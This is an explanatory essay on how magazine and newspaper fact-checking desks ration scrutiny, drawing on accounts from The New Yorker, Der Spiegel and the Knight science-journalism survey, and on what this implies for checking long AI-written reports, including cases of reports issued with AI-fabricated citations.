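# How fact-checking desks allocate scrutiny, and what carries over to checking long AI documents

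## What fact-checkers do and why long AI documents are hard to check

Fact-checking means comparing the factual statements in a text with evidence to find out which of them are wrong. The term covers two occupations. Editorial fact-checkers work for a publication and verify its stories before it prints them. Political fact-checkers, such as those at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and Snopes, publish verdicts on what politicians and other public figures have already said. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes political fact-checking as a watchdog's work and editorial fact-checking as in-house quality control.

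American magazines turned editorial checking into a job. *Time*, which started in 1923 by condensing other outlets' news, set up a research department to verify every word before publication. *The New Yorker* began checking in earnest after its 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay contained so many errors that her mother threatened to sue for libel (Dickey, *The Rise and Fall of Facts*, 2019).

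Neither occupation has time to check everything. Political fact-checkers face far more false claims than they can check. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026), a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, puts the number at hundreds of thousands a day and proposes a way to pick the ones likely to do the most harm. Deciding which claims or texts to check first, and which not to check at all, is called triage.

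Editorial desks mostly make that choice by type of story, and Borel and colleagues sort their habits into three models. In the magazine model, a checker who neither reported nor edited the story compares each statement with the writer's source material and sometimes interviews the people in the story again. The print edition of *Smithsonian* worked this way at the time of their study. In the newspaper model, which the *Washington Post* used for science coverage, the reporter is responsible for the facts, though copy editors may lightly check names and dates. Editors query only statements that sound wrong to them, which many described as a "sniff test." The hybrid model uses both methods. *Quanta Magazine* used the newspaper model for shorter items and checked complex or legally sensitive features line by line.

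Anyone who receives a long document from a language model (an AI system that writes text) now faces the same kind of choice, usually alone and without a fact-checking desk's routines.

### How many claims a page holds

A claim, in what follows, is a single statement in a text that can be checked against evidence. Sentences often hold several. Here is an invented paragraph of the sort that turns up in policy reports, about a town that does not exist:

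> In 2021 the port town of Eastmere closed eleven streets beside its primary schools to cars at drop-off time. Injuries to children on those streets fell by 40% within two years (Eastmere Transport Office, 2023). Parents welcomed the change, which cost less than one new set of traffic lights, and nine other towns have since copied it.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Eastmere is a port town | A map |
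| It closed streets beside its primary schools to cars at drop-off time | The council's order |
| There were eleven streets | The list attached to the order |
| The closures began in 2021 | The date on the order |
| Injuries to children there fell by 40% within two years | Collision records from before and after |
| A 2023 Transport Office document reports that fall | The document |
| Parents welcomed the change | A survey, with its sample and its wording |
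| It cost less than one set of traffic lights | The scheme's accounts and a price for the lights |
| Nine other towns have such schemes | The names of the towns |
| Those towns copied Eastmere | Someone who planned the schemes there |

That makes ten claims in under sixty words. Another checker might count eight or twelve, and the error rate depends on the unit counted. If only the number of streets is wrong, the error rate is one in ten by claim and one in three by sentence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well experts and software verify AI research reports, marks a whole sentence down if any part of it fails. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such reports, splits the text more finely, and its human annotators found about seven claims per paragraph.

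A long AI report can contain hundreds of claims to check. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) had four AI systems write company memos with a target of 900 to 1,200 words, and extracted an average of 48 to 63 claims per memo, depending on the system. That is roughly fifty claims per thousand words if the memos stayed near the middle of their target. Reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find with citations, are much longer; *DRBench Pro* (2026) measured average lengths from about 4,100 to 9,000 words for three of these systems. At the memos' density, such a report would contain some 200 to 450 claims. This is a crude extrapolation from one genre to another, but it agrees with Huang and colleagues, who found in a pilot that a single report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements. There are also many citations to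 check. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) typically found 74 to 78 in-text citations in reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words.

### Truth, support and fairness

To check whether Eastmere's 40% figure is true, a checker would have to go to the collision records. It is easier to check whether the cited source supports the figure, because the checker only has to find the Transport Office document and read the relevant page. This second property, called citation support, covers both whether the source exists and whether it contains what the text attributes to it.

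Whether a cited document supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. The document may report a 40% fall in injuries because its author miscounted, or injuries may really have fallen by 40% while the document is about bus lanes. Huang and colleagues object to the common practice of judging AI reports by their citations alone, because a source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and because many claims have no citation to check. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem of uncited claims with a passage on solar cells. One sentence gives a laboratory efficiency and cites a source. The next explains the gain and relies on the same source without citing it again. A later sentence says the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, and although this claim has no source, it looks as well supported as the sentences around it.

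Fairness is harder to judge. Suppose that injuries on the eleven streets fell from ten to six, but fell just as fast in the rest of Eastmere. All ten claims in the table could be correct, and a reader would still believe that the closures had been shown to protect children. Dickey writes that a perfectly checked magazine article can be fundamentally wrong in its assumptions or conclusions. AI reports can mislead in their own ways. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tested report-writing systems with explicit instructions to state the conditions under which a result held, to say where documents disagree instead of silently taking a side, and not to combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the documents establish. Each instruction guards against a way of misleading readers with real sources. A line-by-line check can catch a missing condition if the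 checker reads enough of the source around the quoted figure, but it is poorly suited to noticing which studies the writer left out.

### Minutes to write, days to check

A deep research system produces a report of several thousand words in minutes. A careful human check takes hundreds of times longer. Borel and colleagues report that *Discover* magazine's target was up to 25 hours for checking a 3,100-word feature, or about eight hours per thousand words. At that pace, a 9,000-word report would take one checker more than seventy hours.

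This figure could be too pessimistic, because magazine checkers telephone people and a reader of an AI report may not need to. A more optimistic one comes from *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, in which Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 lay readers a data-driven article, the dataset behind it and a set of AI checking tools. The readers reached about six verdicts each in about 24 minutes. At four minutes a claim, a report with 200 to 450 claims would still take thirteen to thirty hours to check, and few reports lay out their evidence so conveniently. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take a specialist hours, and that annotators' attention faded as a session went on.

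Someone with a free afternoon will examine perhaps sixty claims and will miss some of the errors among them. The detection rate is the share of errors in the examined text that a checker finds, so it doesn't account for errors in text that nobody examined. If a report contains ten errors, and a checker reads the half that holds five of them and finds four, the detection rate is 80%, but six errors are still in the document.

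Magazine checkers also have the writer's help. Many outlets require writers to hand over an annotated draft that marks the source of each fact, along with transcripts and contact details, and checkers can ask the writer about anything unclear. The recipient of an AI report generally has only the text and a reference list, and the references may be made up.

### Reports issued with invented references

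Human oversight of AI often consists of a person reading what a system wrote and deciding whether to rely on it. Several organisations have recently shown publicly how this can fail.

The best documented case is from Australia, where the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software and rules behind a welfare-compliance system for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Its final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025), and included references to academic papers that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, whose enquiry is recorded in correspondence from the department.

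Deloitte (2025) explained how the citation errors arose in a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September. Near the end of the job, its staff had given generative AI tools the source list and draft citations and prompted them to complete the citations according to a style guide. The entries that the journalist's newspaper queried included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford and articles, complete with volume, issue and page numbers, attributed to Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. An editor's sniff test would have helped little, since nothing about these entries sounds wrong. Deloitte also said in the letter that staff had reviewed the tools' output, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later, in a formal apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters are hard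 to reconcile, but some review clearly took place, and an outside specialist then found what it had missed. Paoli (2025) reported that the firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000.

In remarks that Newsday published, Rudge, the academic who found the errors, called the invented quotation more serious than the false references because it misstated the law to a government in what was in effect an audit of legal compliance. Deloitte wrote in the corrected version that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a sound finding can have a bad footnote, but a reader who has only the footnote to go on cannot tell whether the finding is sound.

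In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI after an internal inquiry confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and that the lapse proved "why vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) reports at least six fabricated citations out of 67 sources. If there were exactly six, a reader who looked up ten references at random would have had about a 36% chance of missing all six fabrications.

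Other firms have followed. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about their use of AI (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). In November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, 2026). These cases show that such errors get past large organisations with reputations to protect, but not how often, because invented sources go unnoticed when nobody looks them up.

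### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors the text originally contained, and most writing about fact-checking lacks that number. Checkers' own accounts are the best guide to what a full check involves, but checkers cannot report errors they never noticed. Surveys show how common a practice is. Interview studies explain how people choose what to check but don't measure whether they chose well. Audits of printed articles come closer because researchers go back to the people or documents behind a story and count the mistakes, though they seldom learn how many the desk had already removed. Inquiries into famous fabrications trace one failure through everyone who handled it, but these cases became known because they were disasters.

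Experimenters can measure detection exactly by planting the errors themselves, but usually on tasks much simpler than checking a research report. Researchers have also measured where errors occur in long AI-written documents and run trials of people checking AI text with machine help, though both kinds of results can go out of date when the models change. Sampling theory remains valid when models change, and it can be used to calculate the probability that a document is reliable after a partial check has found no errors. That calculation requires a believable error rate and detection rate, which have to come from the empirical work.

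## Checkers' own accounts of a full line-by-line check

The most detailed descriptions of a full check come from people who have done the work at *The New Yorker*, *The Atlantic* and the German weekly *Der Spiegel*, which are all big operations. Nearly 30 people work in checking at *The New Yorker*, according to *What's a Fact Anyway* by McIntosh, who runs the department and thinks accuracy comes from "labor, at scale". A check at *The Atlantic* takes from a few hours for a very short article to months for a complicated one with legal risks.

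### Taking the story apart

Rolzhausen (2023), in *Word by Word, Line by Line*, describes checking part of Graeme Wood's 2015 *Atlantic* feature on the Islamic State. A checker first reads the piece several times and studies the subject. The author then supplies a copy with the sources in footnotes, or talks the checker through it, so the checker learns where each part came from and which sources may be difficult or sensitive. Rolzhausen calls the next question the most important: "What is the author most worried about?" This is a quick way to decide what to check most closely, because the author knows where the reporting is weak. It depends on the author remembering the reporting and being willing to admit doubts.

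Next, Rolzhausen underlines every checkable fact in red pencil. Passages with legal risk get red marker and circled stars, meaning they need checking three times. Each confirmed fact gets a check mark. In *How fact-checking and reporting mix*, Williams (2020) describes a panel of current and former *New Yorker* checkers who work in much the same way. Alexandra Schwartz told the audience that most of a piece ends up underlined, and that checkers put a squiggly line through each item once they have verified it or decided it needs no check. These marks show which underlined statements nobody has dealt with yet.

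In *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture, Canby, then the department's head, gives examples of what checkers look for. If the writer John McPhee used a US Geological Survey report, the checker makes sure that McPhee read it correctly. If the novelist John le Carré wrote that his con-man father ran for Parliament in 1950, the checker makes sure that it wasn't 1949 or 1951. A full check therefore covers both whether a source supports what the writer took from it, as with McPhee, and whether a statement is true, as with le Carré.

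Checkers also need the writer's raw material. *New Yorker* writers used to hand over books, clippings and telephone numbers but keep their notes. That changed after a long libel case in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the magazine and its writer Janet Malcolm over a 1983 profile, alleging that Malcolm had rearranged and fabricated quotations. A court cleared Malcolm in 1994, but the magazine still began to insist on notes, tapes and transcripts. In a later talk, covered in Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017), Canby attributed the change to a Supreme Court opinion in the case, which made magazines responsible for quotations in a way they hadn't been before.

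Notes contain errors too. A reporter writing by hand takes down key phrases while listening to the next sentence, and may write up the best remark of the day later from memory. Canby's department therefore wants both the notes and a phone call to the person quoted. Some reporters routinely prepare a file for checkers. The freelance investigative journalist Rose, in *Von der Behauptung zur Tatsache*, describes giving every statement in a finished article a footnote and up to three supporting documents.

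### Deciding which sources to trust

In *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*, Janssen sets out the rules for choosing evidence at *Der Spiegel*'s checking department, which he led. Checkers should get the full text of a study instead of a press release about it, and a company's accounts instead of a summary. They should prefer sources that separate fact from opinion and show where their information came from, and be wary of any that get basic facts wrong. They should also look beyond the sources used by the article's author and find better ones if they can.

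The German business magazine *brand eins* has the same rule. In the 2010 conference volume that contains Rose's essay, the magazine's two checkers explain that they follow it because confirming that the author read a source correctly isn't yet verification. The source itself can be wrong, as the weekly *Stern* found with an article on the industrialist Giovanni Agnelli. The author wrote that Agnelli had served in the parliament in Rome, and a standard German biographical archive contained the same claim. But newspaper articles from the year in question didn't mention even a candidacy. The member of parliament was Agnelli's brother Umberto.

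Agreement among many sources can be just as misleading. In the same volume, *Der Spiegel* describes how its checker Klaus Falkenberg checked the statement that coffee is the world's second-largest commodity market after oil, which the author had taken from a newspaper. Falkenberg found 29 articles in the magazine's archive that made the same claim, none of which gave a source. Wikipedia disputed the claim and cited a trade journal article, which referred to three international bodies. One of these, the International Coffee Organization, made a narrower claim that in many years coffee had ranked second to oil as a source of foreign exchange for developing countries.

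Falkenberg then looked for figures. United Nations food statistics put the trade in raw coffee at $13.6 billion in 2007, behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken. Even the narrower claim about developing countries had been out of date for years. As a last attempt to rescue the superlative, Falkenberg looked up trading in commodity contracts, where coffee came eighteenth. The sentence came out of the manuscript. (The published account ranks coffee fifth among agricultural commodities while naming five that were ahead of it, so a small error survived even in professional checkers' description of their own work.)

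The search took 20 minutes and cost nothing in database fees. It was probably harder than the average check, since many names and dates take seconds to confirm.

Arno Nehlsen, who ran checking at the magazine *GEO* until 2009, says in the conference volume that the goal of checking is agreement with a source that the checker considers reliable. This is a more modest goal than truth, and the result is only as good as the checker's judgement of sources.

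### Calling the people in the story

*The New Yorker*'s checkers try to speak to everyone a story mentions, including people it doesn't quote. A 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team fighting to retake Mosul mentioned 42 people, and two checkers began phoning all of them. Some were in combat and asked the checkers to call back later.

Checkers at the magazine never read quotations back word for word, because people who hear their own words tend to want to improve them. Instead, they go over the substance with the person quoted. If the person denies having said something, the checker has the notes or the tape. The checker can offer to correct a fact but not to redo the interview. *The Atlantic*, by contrast, reviews quotations with the people who gave them, although an objection alone doesn't keep a quotation out. Checkers at *brand eins* don't contact a writer's sources at all and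 leave any follow-up questions to the writer.

A call Rolzhausen made while checking the Islamic State article changed an attribution. Wood had written that the group's leaders were obliged to declare a caliphate, according to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners to join it. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the source wasn't exactly a friend but someone he talked to in chat rooms. Wood realised who this was, and the final article attributed the view to a Western convert within the group's ranks.

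The draft also stated that leaders who failed to appoint a caliph would "remove themselves from Islam". Rolzhausen checked this with a preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar of its ideology, and both thought the wording too strong. Cerantonio had originally said it to Wood, but gave a milder version when Rolzhausen asked about it directly. Wood's notes would presumably have supported the stronger version.

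The calls also warn people about what will be published. Canby compares checking to a series of "controlled explosions", since it is better for people to blow up before publication than after. The calls matter even more when a source is anonymous. Canby told the Hamburg conference whose proceedings include Rose's essay that perhaps five or six people at the magazine know who such a source is, and that only the checkers among them speak to and cross-examine the source.

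### Agreeing on changes, and what happens to the rest

Rolzhausen tries to offer the author alternative wording for every problem. When a checker can't think of an easy solution, it is often because they haven't fully understood the problem and need to keep researching.

At *Der Spiegel*, the checker and the author finish by discussing the corrections until they agree on a final version. The author enters the changes. The checker then rechecks the corrections, along with anything else that has changed, and marks any that the author rejected. This second check guards against errors introduced by editing after the first check, a source of error that is easy to forget.

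Checkers cannot always confirm or refute a statement. *Der Spiegel*'s 1949 rules required leaving out anything in doubt. A milder remedy is to reword the statement so that it claims only what the evidence supports. The claim attributed to Cerantonio's "friends", for example, stayed in the article with a more exact description of who had made it.

According to *Commonweal*, which relies on an article by McPhee, *The New Yorker* usually cuts a statement that could in theory be verified but hasn't been. It runs a statement that nobody could verify "on author", which means that the writer alone vouches for it, and occasionally does the same with one that could have been verified. The *Commonweal* writer thought of the phrase when reading a profile of the philosopher Derek Parfit, which said that there was "something not-there about him", a claim that no document or telephone call could settle.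 Checkers at *Brand eins* similarly mark passages "nicht festzustellen" (not ascertainable) when the writer takes sole responsibility for them.

These labels stay on the desk's copy, so a reader of the printed magazine can't tell an on-author sentence from one that a checker confirmed with two documents and a call.

Checkers treat few things as beyond checking. McIntosh told the 2020 panel that people's thoughts need particular care. Jiayang Fan, a former checker who became a staff writer, remembered that when she wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, the checker asked whether she had documentation for it.

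### Where the effort goes

*The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic* both try to check every fact, but they spend far more time on some facts than on others, and the most on those that carry legal risk. The most extreme check Canby remembers was for a 30,000-word article by Lawrence Wright about the Church of Scientology, which has a reputation for suing. Canby assigned two checkers, one of whom worked on it for six months. The church would take questions only by email, so that checker sent 938. Church representatives eventually came with 47 binders, four lawyers and two publicists, and spent a day going through the list with the checkers, the writer, the editors and the magazine's lawyer. Many of their answers were just "right" or "wrong", which Canby found unhelpful, but over the day the representatives let slip enough to lead the checkers to new sources.

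Desks also choose which checkers get which pieces. In *When Fact-Checking Meant Something*, Choi recalls being assigned the "softballs" at *The New Yorker* in the mid-1990s, such as a reassessment of the opera singer Maria Callas with no set publication date. Pieces that might lead to a lawsuit or an international incident, or ruin somebody, went to others, including Choi's office mate, who calmly took calls from frantic White House staff. Choi attributes this partly to being a decent checker but not one quick enough to handle breaking news.

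Checkers also take extra care when a subject is hostile. Drafts of Seymour Hersh's investigative pieces might reach them on a Monday and go to press that Friday, and in that time they had to reduce their queries for the Pentagon or the White House to nine or ten fairly general questions. One Defense Department official replied that the magazine was about to become an accessory to "journalistic fraud". Canby says that after letters like this the checkers go back to their sources to make doubly sure, and that the magazine always prints at least one strong denial.

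A checker may also have to do more than compare texts when a story is second-hand. Lo (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Anonymous*, describes a *New Yorker* investigation into why a federal court district in Georgia had no public defenders' office. People told the reporter, Charles Bethea, a rumour from the 1980s that the chief judge had made the head of a short-lived defenders' office sign a resignation letter before it opened, so that the judge could close it at will. The judge was dead, and Bethea couldn't reach the lawyer who had headed the office. Lo left the lawyer a voicemail setting out what the article would say, and the lawyer rang back and confirmed the story.

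A detail can also deserve suspicion because it is so appealing. Nehlsen warns about superlatives, which journalists love but which are hard to verify because the checker must, in principle, rule out every other case. A report in the conference volume mentions a story that births rose sharply in some Dutch villages nine months after a power cut. Versions of this story keep turning up in different places. Journalism students in Tilburg investigated the Dutch version and found it was false.

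Nehlsen says that beginners tend to check too much and lose sight of what matters, and that experience brings a kind of "seventh sense" for errors. That may well be true, but nobody in these accounts tested it, and checkers get little feedback about errors they miss.

The extra effort doesn't always go where errors are likely. Canby and a colleague spent two months checking *The New Yorker*'s excerpts from Neil Sheehan's history of the Vietnam War. They travelled to Washington because Sheehan's sources filled 25 heavy file cabinets, and they rearranged their days because he didn't get up until three in the afternoon. By Canby's account, they found nothing to correct and begged Sheehan for "one little thing we can change". This was a poor use of two checkers if the aim was to remove the most errors per hour. It makes more sense as a way to gain confidence in a long and contentious piece of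 history, although the checkers could only know afterwards that Sheehan's work was so accurate.

Priorities change when time runs out. Janssen lists what *Der Spiegel*'s checkers look at first:

- times and dates
- contradictions within the text
- names and job titles
- the wording and context of quotations
- how current and trustworthy the sources are

Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team* reports a similar order for online articles that the team has only about half an hour to check. Most of these items are quick to check and embarrassing to get wrong. Fan told the 2020 panel that a misspelled name makes readers doubt everything else. But a wrong name is seldom the error that would mislead readers most, so a short check is guided partly by what the team can finish in time rather than by what could do harm. *Der Spiegel*'s last-minute checklist in the conference volume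 does include one more serious item, whether the writer has put any accusations to the person accused.

Checking fairness and logic is a different kind of work, which the checkers at *The New Yorker* took on more or less by accident. In the 1990s the magazine began to run more topical stories, and pieces of 8,000 to 12,000 words would arrive on a Thursday to close the following Wednesday. The editors were too busy to consider them as a whole. When a problem came up, Canby recalls, they would ask the checkers, "Why didn't you warn us?" So the checkers began to look at how a story framed its subject and whether the argument left out something important.

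### Checkers who also help with the research

At the Hamburg conference, Canby described two American traditions. *Time* and *Newsweek* used reporter-researchers, who helped put stories together and sometimes conducted interviews. *The New Yorker* keeps its checkers out of the reporting and gives them a finished manuscript to examine piece by piece. Canby calls this a system of checks and balances, but his reason for it is mostly practical. Writers want almost unlimited help, and checkers who gave it would have no time left to check.

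*Der Spiegel* combines the two jobs in a department called Dokumentation, which grew out of the magazine's archive. In 2010 the department had the equivalent of about 80 full-time staff, including about 70 fact-checkers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010). *The New Yorker* had 16 checkers at the time. A more recent profile, *Der Spiegel*, puts the number of fact-checkers at around 60. Even a department of this size can't check all the articles the magazine now publishes each day, according to Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel*. The department has built a prototype AI tool to flag doubtful statements for its checkers.

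The department matches checkers to subjects. Its staff have included physicists, lawyers, historians and scholars of Islam, and in 2010 a former doctor checked the medical stories. These specialists know where to look and which journals to trust. *The New Yorker* relies more on generalists. McIntosh told the 2020 panel that having to check stories on any subject is one of the hardest parts of the job, because learning a subject very fast can lead to mistakes.

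*Der Spiegel*'s specialists help writers with research early in the week and check the finished articles on Thursday and Friday. At the conference, somebody asked whether checking their own research was a conflict of interest. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, told Columbia Journalism Review that he didn't think so. He said it would be a problem if people checked articles they had written themselves, but the author adds a lot of new material, and already knowing some of the sources is almost an advantage because the checker had plenty of time to choose them. He added that the checker and author start the week as a team and their relationship becomes more adversarial later.

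Pult's reply is convincing for material the author found, because a fresh reader checks it, but weaker for material the checker supplied. A researcher who picks a bad source later decides whether that same source is good enough, and having chosen it carefully is a reason to be less suspicious of it. The department's rules partly address this by calling for sources other than the author's and for the relevant specialists to give complex passages a second reading. But neither Janssen nor Pult says how often a second specialist catches a colleague's mistake.

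Too much distance between checker and writer also causes trouble. Rose complains that when he last wrote for *Der Spiegel*, its editors wanted only extracts from his documents. The checkers then sent him questions through the editors, and his answers went back the same way. This is one contributor's grievance about one article, but it is plausible that relaying questions and answers distorts them. Even an independent checker may need to talk to the writer directly.

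### Caught errors and reputations

Even a good writer's draft can contain many mistakes. Zach Helfand's draft of his September 2025 *New Yorker* article about the magazine's checking department had 79 errors. A 2008 thesis counted 1,153 corrections in a single issue of *Der Spiegel*. These figures are good evidence that drafts need checking, but they don't show what share of the errors checkers catch. Sheehan's score of zero doesn't show this either. Canby credits the author, and he is very likely right, but two checkers who missed every error would also have reported zero.

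Canby told the Hamburg conference that each issue of *The New Yorker* typically contains one or two small mistakes. That count can include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Readers write in when they know better, as they did when a cartoon penguin asked to be known as an Arctic American, although penguins live in the Antarctic. They are much less likely to write in about an error concerning a private conversation or a field that few subscribers know.

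Reputation is even weaker evidence. McIntosh (2025), in *Trust is a fragile plant*, infers that subscribers trust the process from how upset they are when the magazine gets something wrong. Their reaction shows what readers expect, and Canby himself called the magazine's reputation for accuracy "dangerously high". *Der Spiegel* had the largest checking department of all, yet it printed fabrications by its reporter Claas Relotius until 2018.

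Nearly all of these accounts come from people who run checking departments or used to work in one, and they naturally remember the checks that made good stories. Lo lost the job at *The New Yorker* in November 2025 in a dispute over union activity, and so had more reason than most to be critical. But Lo's anger is at the management, and the checks described in the article went well.

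## Surveys of how publications ration checking

Most publications can't afford the kind of check that *The New Yorker* gives its articles. In October 2017 Deborah Blum, who directs the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, asked 25 science editors at a workshop how many of them regularly worked with fact-checkers. About six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018). Blum knew of no data showing whether the group was typical, so she hired the journalist Brooke Borel to collect some. The resulting 2018 study sorted outlets into the magazine, newspaper and hybrid models.

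### What the Knight study found

Borel and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 247 outlets that cover science, most of them American, and counted answers from 79. They also surveyed 165 journalists, 35 fact-checkers and 22 journalism programmes, for a total of 301 responses, and did 91 interviews. About two-thirds of the outlets didn't answer, and those with a checking routine may have been more willing to reply, so the figures may overstate how common checking was.

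Only 34% of the outlets assigned checking to designated fact-checkers, and another 15% assigned it to copy editors. At 47%, the authors, the editors or both did it. Outlets with large audiences tended to leave it to the writer. Yet about two-thirds of the publications, in print and online alike, said they had formal fact-checking, so many of them must have been counting checks by people who also wrote or edited the stories.

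The questionnaire hadn't allowed for the hybrid model, which the researchers identified only when they interviewed editors. They also learned from the interviews that several publishers used different models for different products.

| Model | Some of the outlets that mainly used it in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Magazine | *Audubon*, *Consumer Reports*, *Popular Science*, *Sierra*, *Smithsonian* and *Wired* in print; *Discover*; the podcasts *Radiolab* and *Science Vs* |
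| Newspaper | *Ars Technica*, *Gizmodo*, *Newsweek*, *Quartz*, *Science*, the *Washington Post*; digital-only stories from *Sierra* and *Smithsonian* |
| Hybrid | *Hakai*, NPR, *Quanta*, *Undark*, *Yale Environment 360*; digital-only stories from *Audubon* and *Wired* |

A few outlets fitted none of these. At *FiveThirtyEight*, which specialised in data, copy editors did a light check, and a quantitative editor reviewed research findings and large datasets when needed. At the *Christian Science Monitor*, which had no dedicated checkers, editors said they went through stories line by line themselves.

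### Online checking before and since

An earlier survey, Columbia Journalism Review's *Tangled Web* (2010), looked at how magazines treated their websites. It sampled about 3,000 consumer magazines and received 665 responses. *Where Do Facts Matter?* (Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin, 2018) reports that 57% used the same checking process for print and online-only material, 27% checked online material less rigorously, 8% didn't check it, and 8% checked nothing.

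In early 2016 Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed the research editors of 11 prominent American magazines with a reputation for careful checking in print. Three did no checking of online content, five checked only long investigative pieces, which they seldom published online, and three gave online stories a short check. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin take the contrast with 2010 as a sign that practice was changing fast. They may be right, but the samples are hard to compare. A magazine that barely checks its print edition can easily check its website to the same standard, but these 11 would have had to repeat a demanding process online. They were also short of staff, and most had only a half or a third of their former number of checkers.

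A few publications did check their websites thoroughly. The former research chief of *Us Weekly*, a celebrity magazine, wrote in *Columbia Journalism Review* that the *Us Weekly* website had two staff research editors, three freelance checkers and a weekend checker before the magazine changed owners. Toronto Metropolitan University (2022) describes *The Walrus* as one of the few Canadian publications to check everything, in print and online.

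No survey of editorial desks on the Knight study's scale seems to have appeared since 2018. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, but these are political fact-checkers. *Fake news and fact-checking*, a study of Canadian newsrooms and journalism schools, is based on 14 interviews. Press Gazette (2026) counted at least 3,434 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2025, and the *Washington Post* proposed in February 2026 to cut a third of its staff. Those figures don't separate checkers and copy editors from other staff. The Knight percentages are therefore best read as describing 2018, and checking is more likely to have become rarer since then than more common.

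### The rules for assigning checks

Borel later wrote the fact-checking chapter of the Knight Science Journalism Program's *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020), which lists the types of story that suit each model. Bloyd-Peshkin and Sivek also published interviews with named editors in Columbia Journalism Review. These sources and the two studies give a fairly consistent set of rules.

| What editors consider | More checking | Less checking or none |
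|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | Long features with many sources, narrative podcasts | Short explainers, news round-ups |
| Legal exposure | Stories of any length that accuse someone of misconduct | Stories that accuse nobody |
| Urgency | Pieces that can wait | Breaking news, studies about to be published |
| The writer's record | Writers new to the outlet | Trusted regulars, experts, former checkers |
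| Origin | The outlet's own reporting | Stories aggregated from other outlets |
| Prominence | The main stories on the home page | The rest of the site |

Legal risk usually overrides other considerations. *Wired* generally didn't check original online stories, but its deputy managing editor, Joanna Pearlstein, said legally sensitive ones got "a review for accuracy". One of the 11 magazines had checkers or lawyers go over its tweets about such stories.

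This rule measures danger to the publisher, which may differ from danger to the reader. The 2018 *Columbia Journalism Review* article mentions several cases in which a watchdog website blamed misreported medical research for harm to patients. In one, a couple put their life savings into opening a clinic as a last attempt to treat the husband's type 1 diabetes. A hopeful story about a treatment accuses nobody, so a lawyer has little reason to stop it. The handbook still tells editors to demand strong evidence for such claims. Its list of big claims includes statements about medical devices or diets that could hurt a reader if they were wrong, sweeping statements about what "scientists say", and findings that contradict most earlier studies. For someone with a single long document, this list is more useful than the rules in the table because it ranks claims within a text instead of whole stories.

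Publications often put urgent stories online first and check them afterwards. One editor told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that a mistake on the website takes five minutes to fix, while one in print stays in a million copies, but others said that old versions of a web page keep circulating. The science editor of *Ars Technica* told Borel and colleagues that its knowledgeable readers often caught errors. That can work for a site with many readers who comment in public, but a report that one person commissions and reads has no such audience.

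Some outlets consider the writer's record when deciding how to check a story. *Undark* considered a writer's experience and whether the magazine had worked with them before. At *Wired*, trained fact-checkers wrote most of the online stories. *The Nation* often published academics on their own subjects, and an editor would spot-check the piece and ask the author to do the same. Another magazine paid the freelance writers of its annual product issue a little extra to check their own work, and warned them that nobody else would. Its editor said this had worked out fine, although many errors could have gone unnoticed without a checker.

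It makes sense for an outlet to spend less time checking writers who make fewer mistakes only if it knows who they are. Supporters of the magazine model told Borel and colleagues that checkers often catch errors in experienced writers' work. The handbook advises editors to track errors and corrections to find weak spots, but in 2018 only a few outlets reported doing anything similar. At most outlets, editors probably relied on a general impression of a writer's record.

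Aggregated stories, which summarise other outlets' reporting, got the least attention. Of the roughly 30 outlets that published them, 51% didn't check them at all, 19% checked only basics such as names and dates, and 30% checked everything in detail. Editors who skip the check rely on the original publisher to have done it, but that publisher may have copied the claim too. This happened with the coffee claim that *Der Spiegel*'s checker found in 29 archived articles.

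### The cost of a full check

Editors most often said money limited their checking, followed by time. *Discover* allowed up to 25 hours to check a 3,100-word feature, or about eight hours per thousand words. It allowed more time per word for short items, with three to four hours for 235 words, or 13 to 17 hours per thousand.

Short items probably take more time per word because a checker has to learn the subject and obtain the sources however short the item is. If we assume a fixed preparation time followed by a steady pace, the two targets imply one to two hours of preparation, then about seven and a half hours per thousand words.

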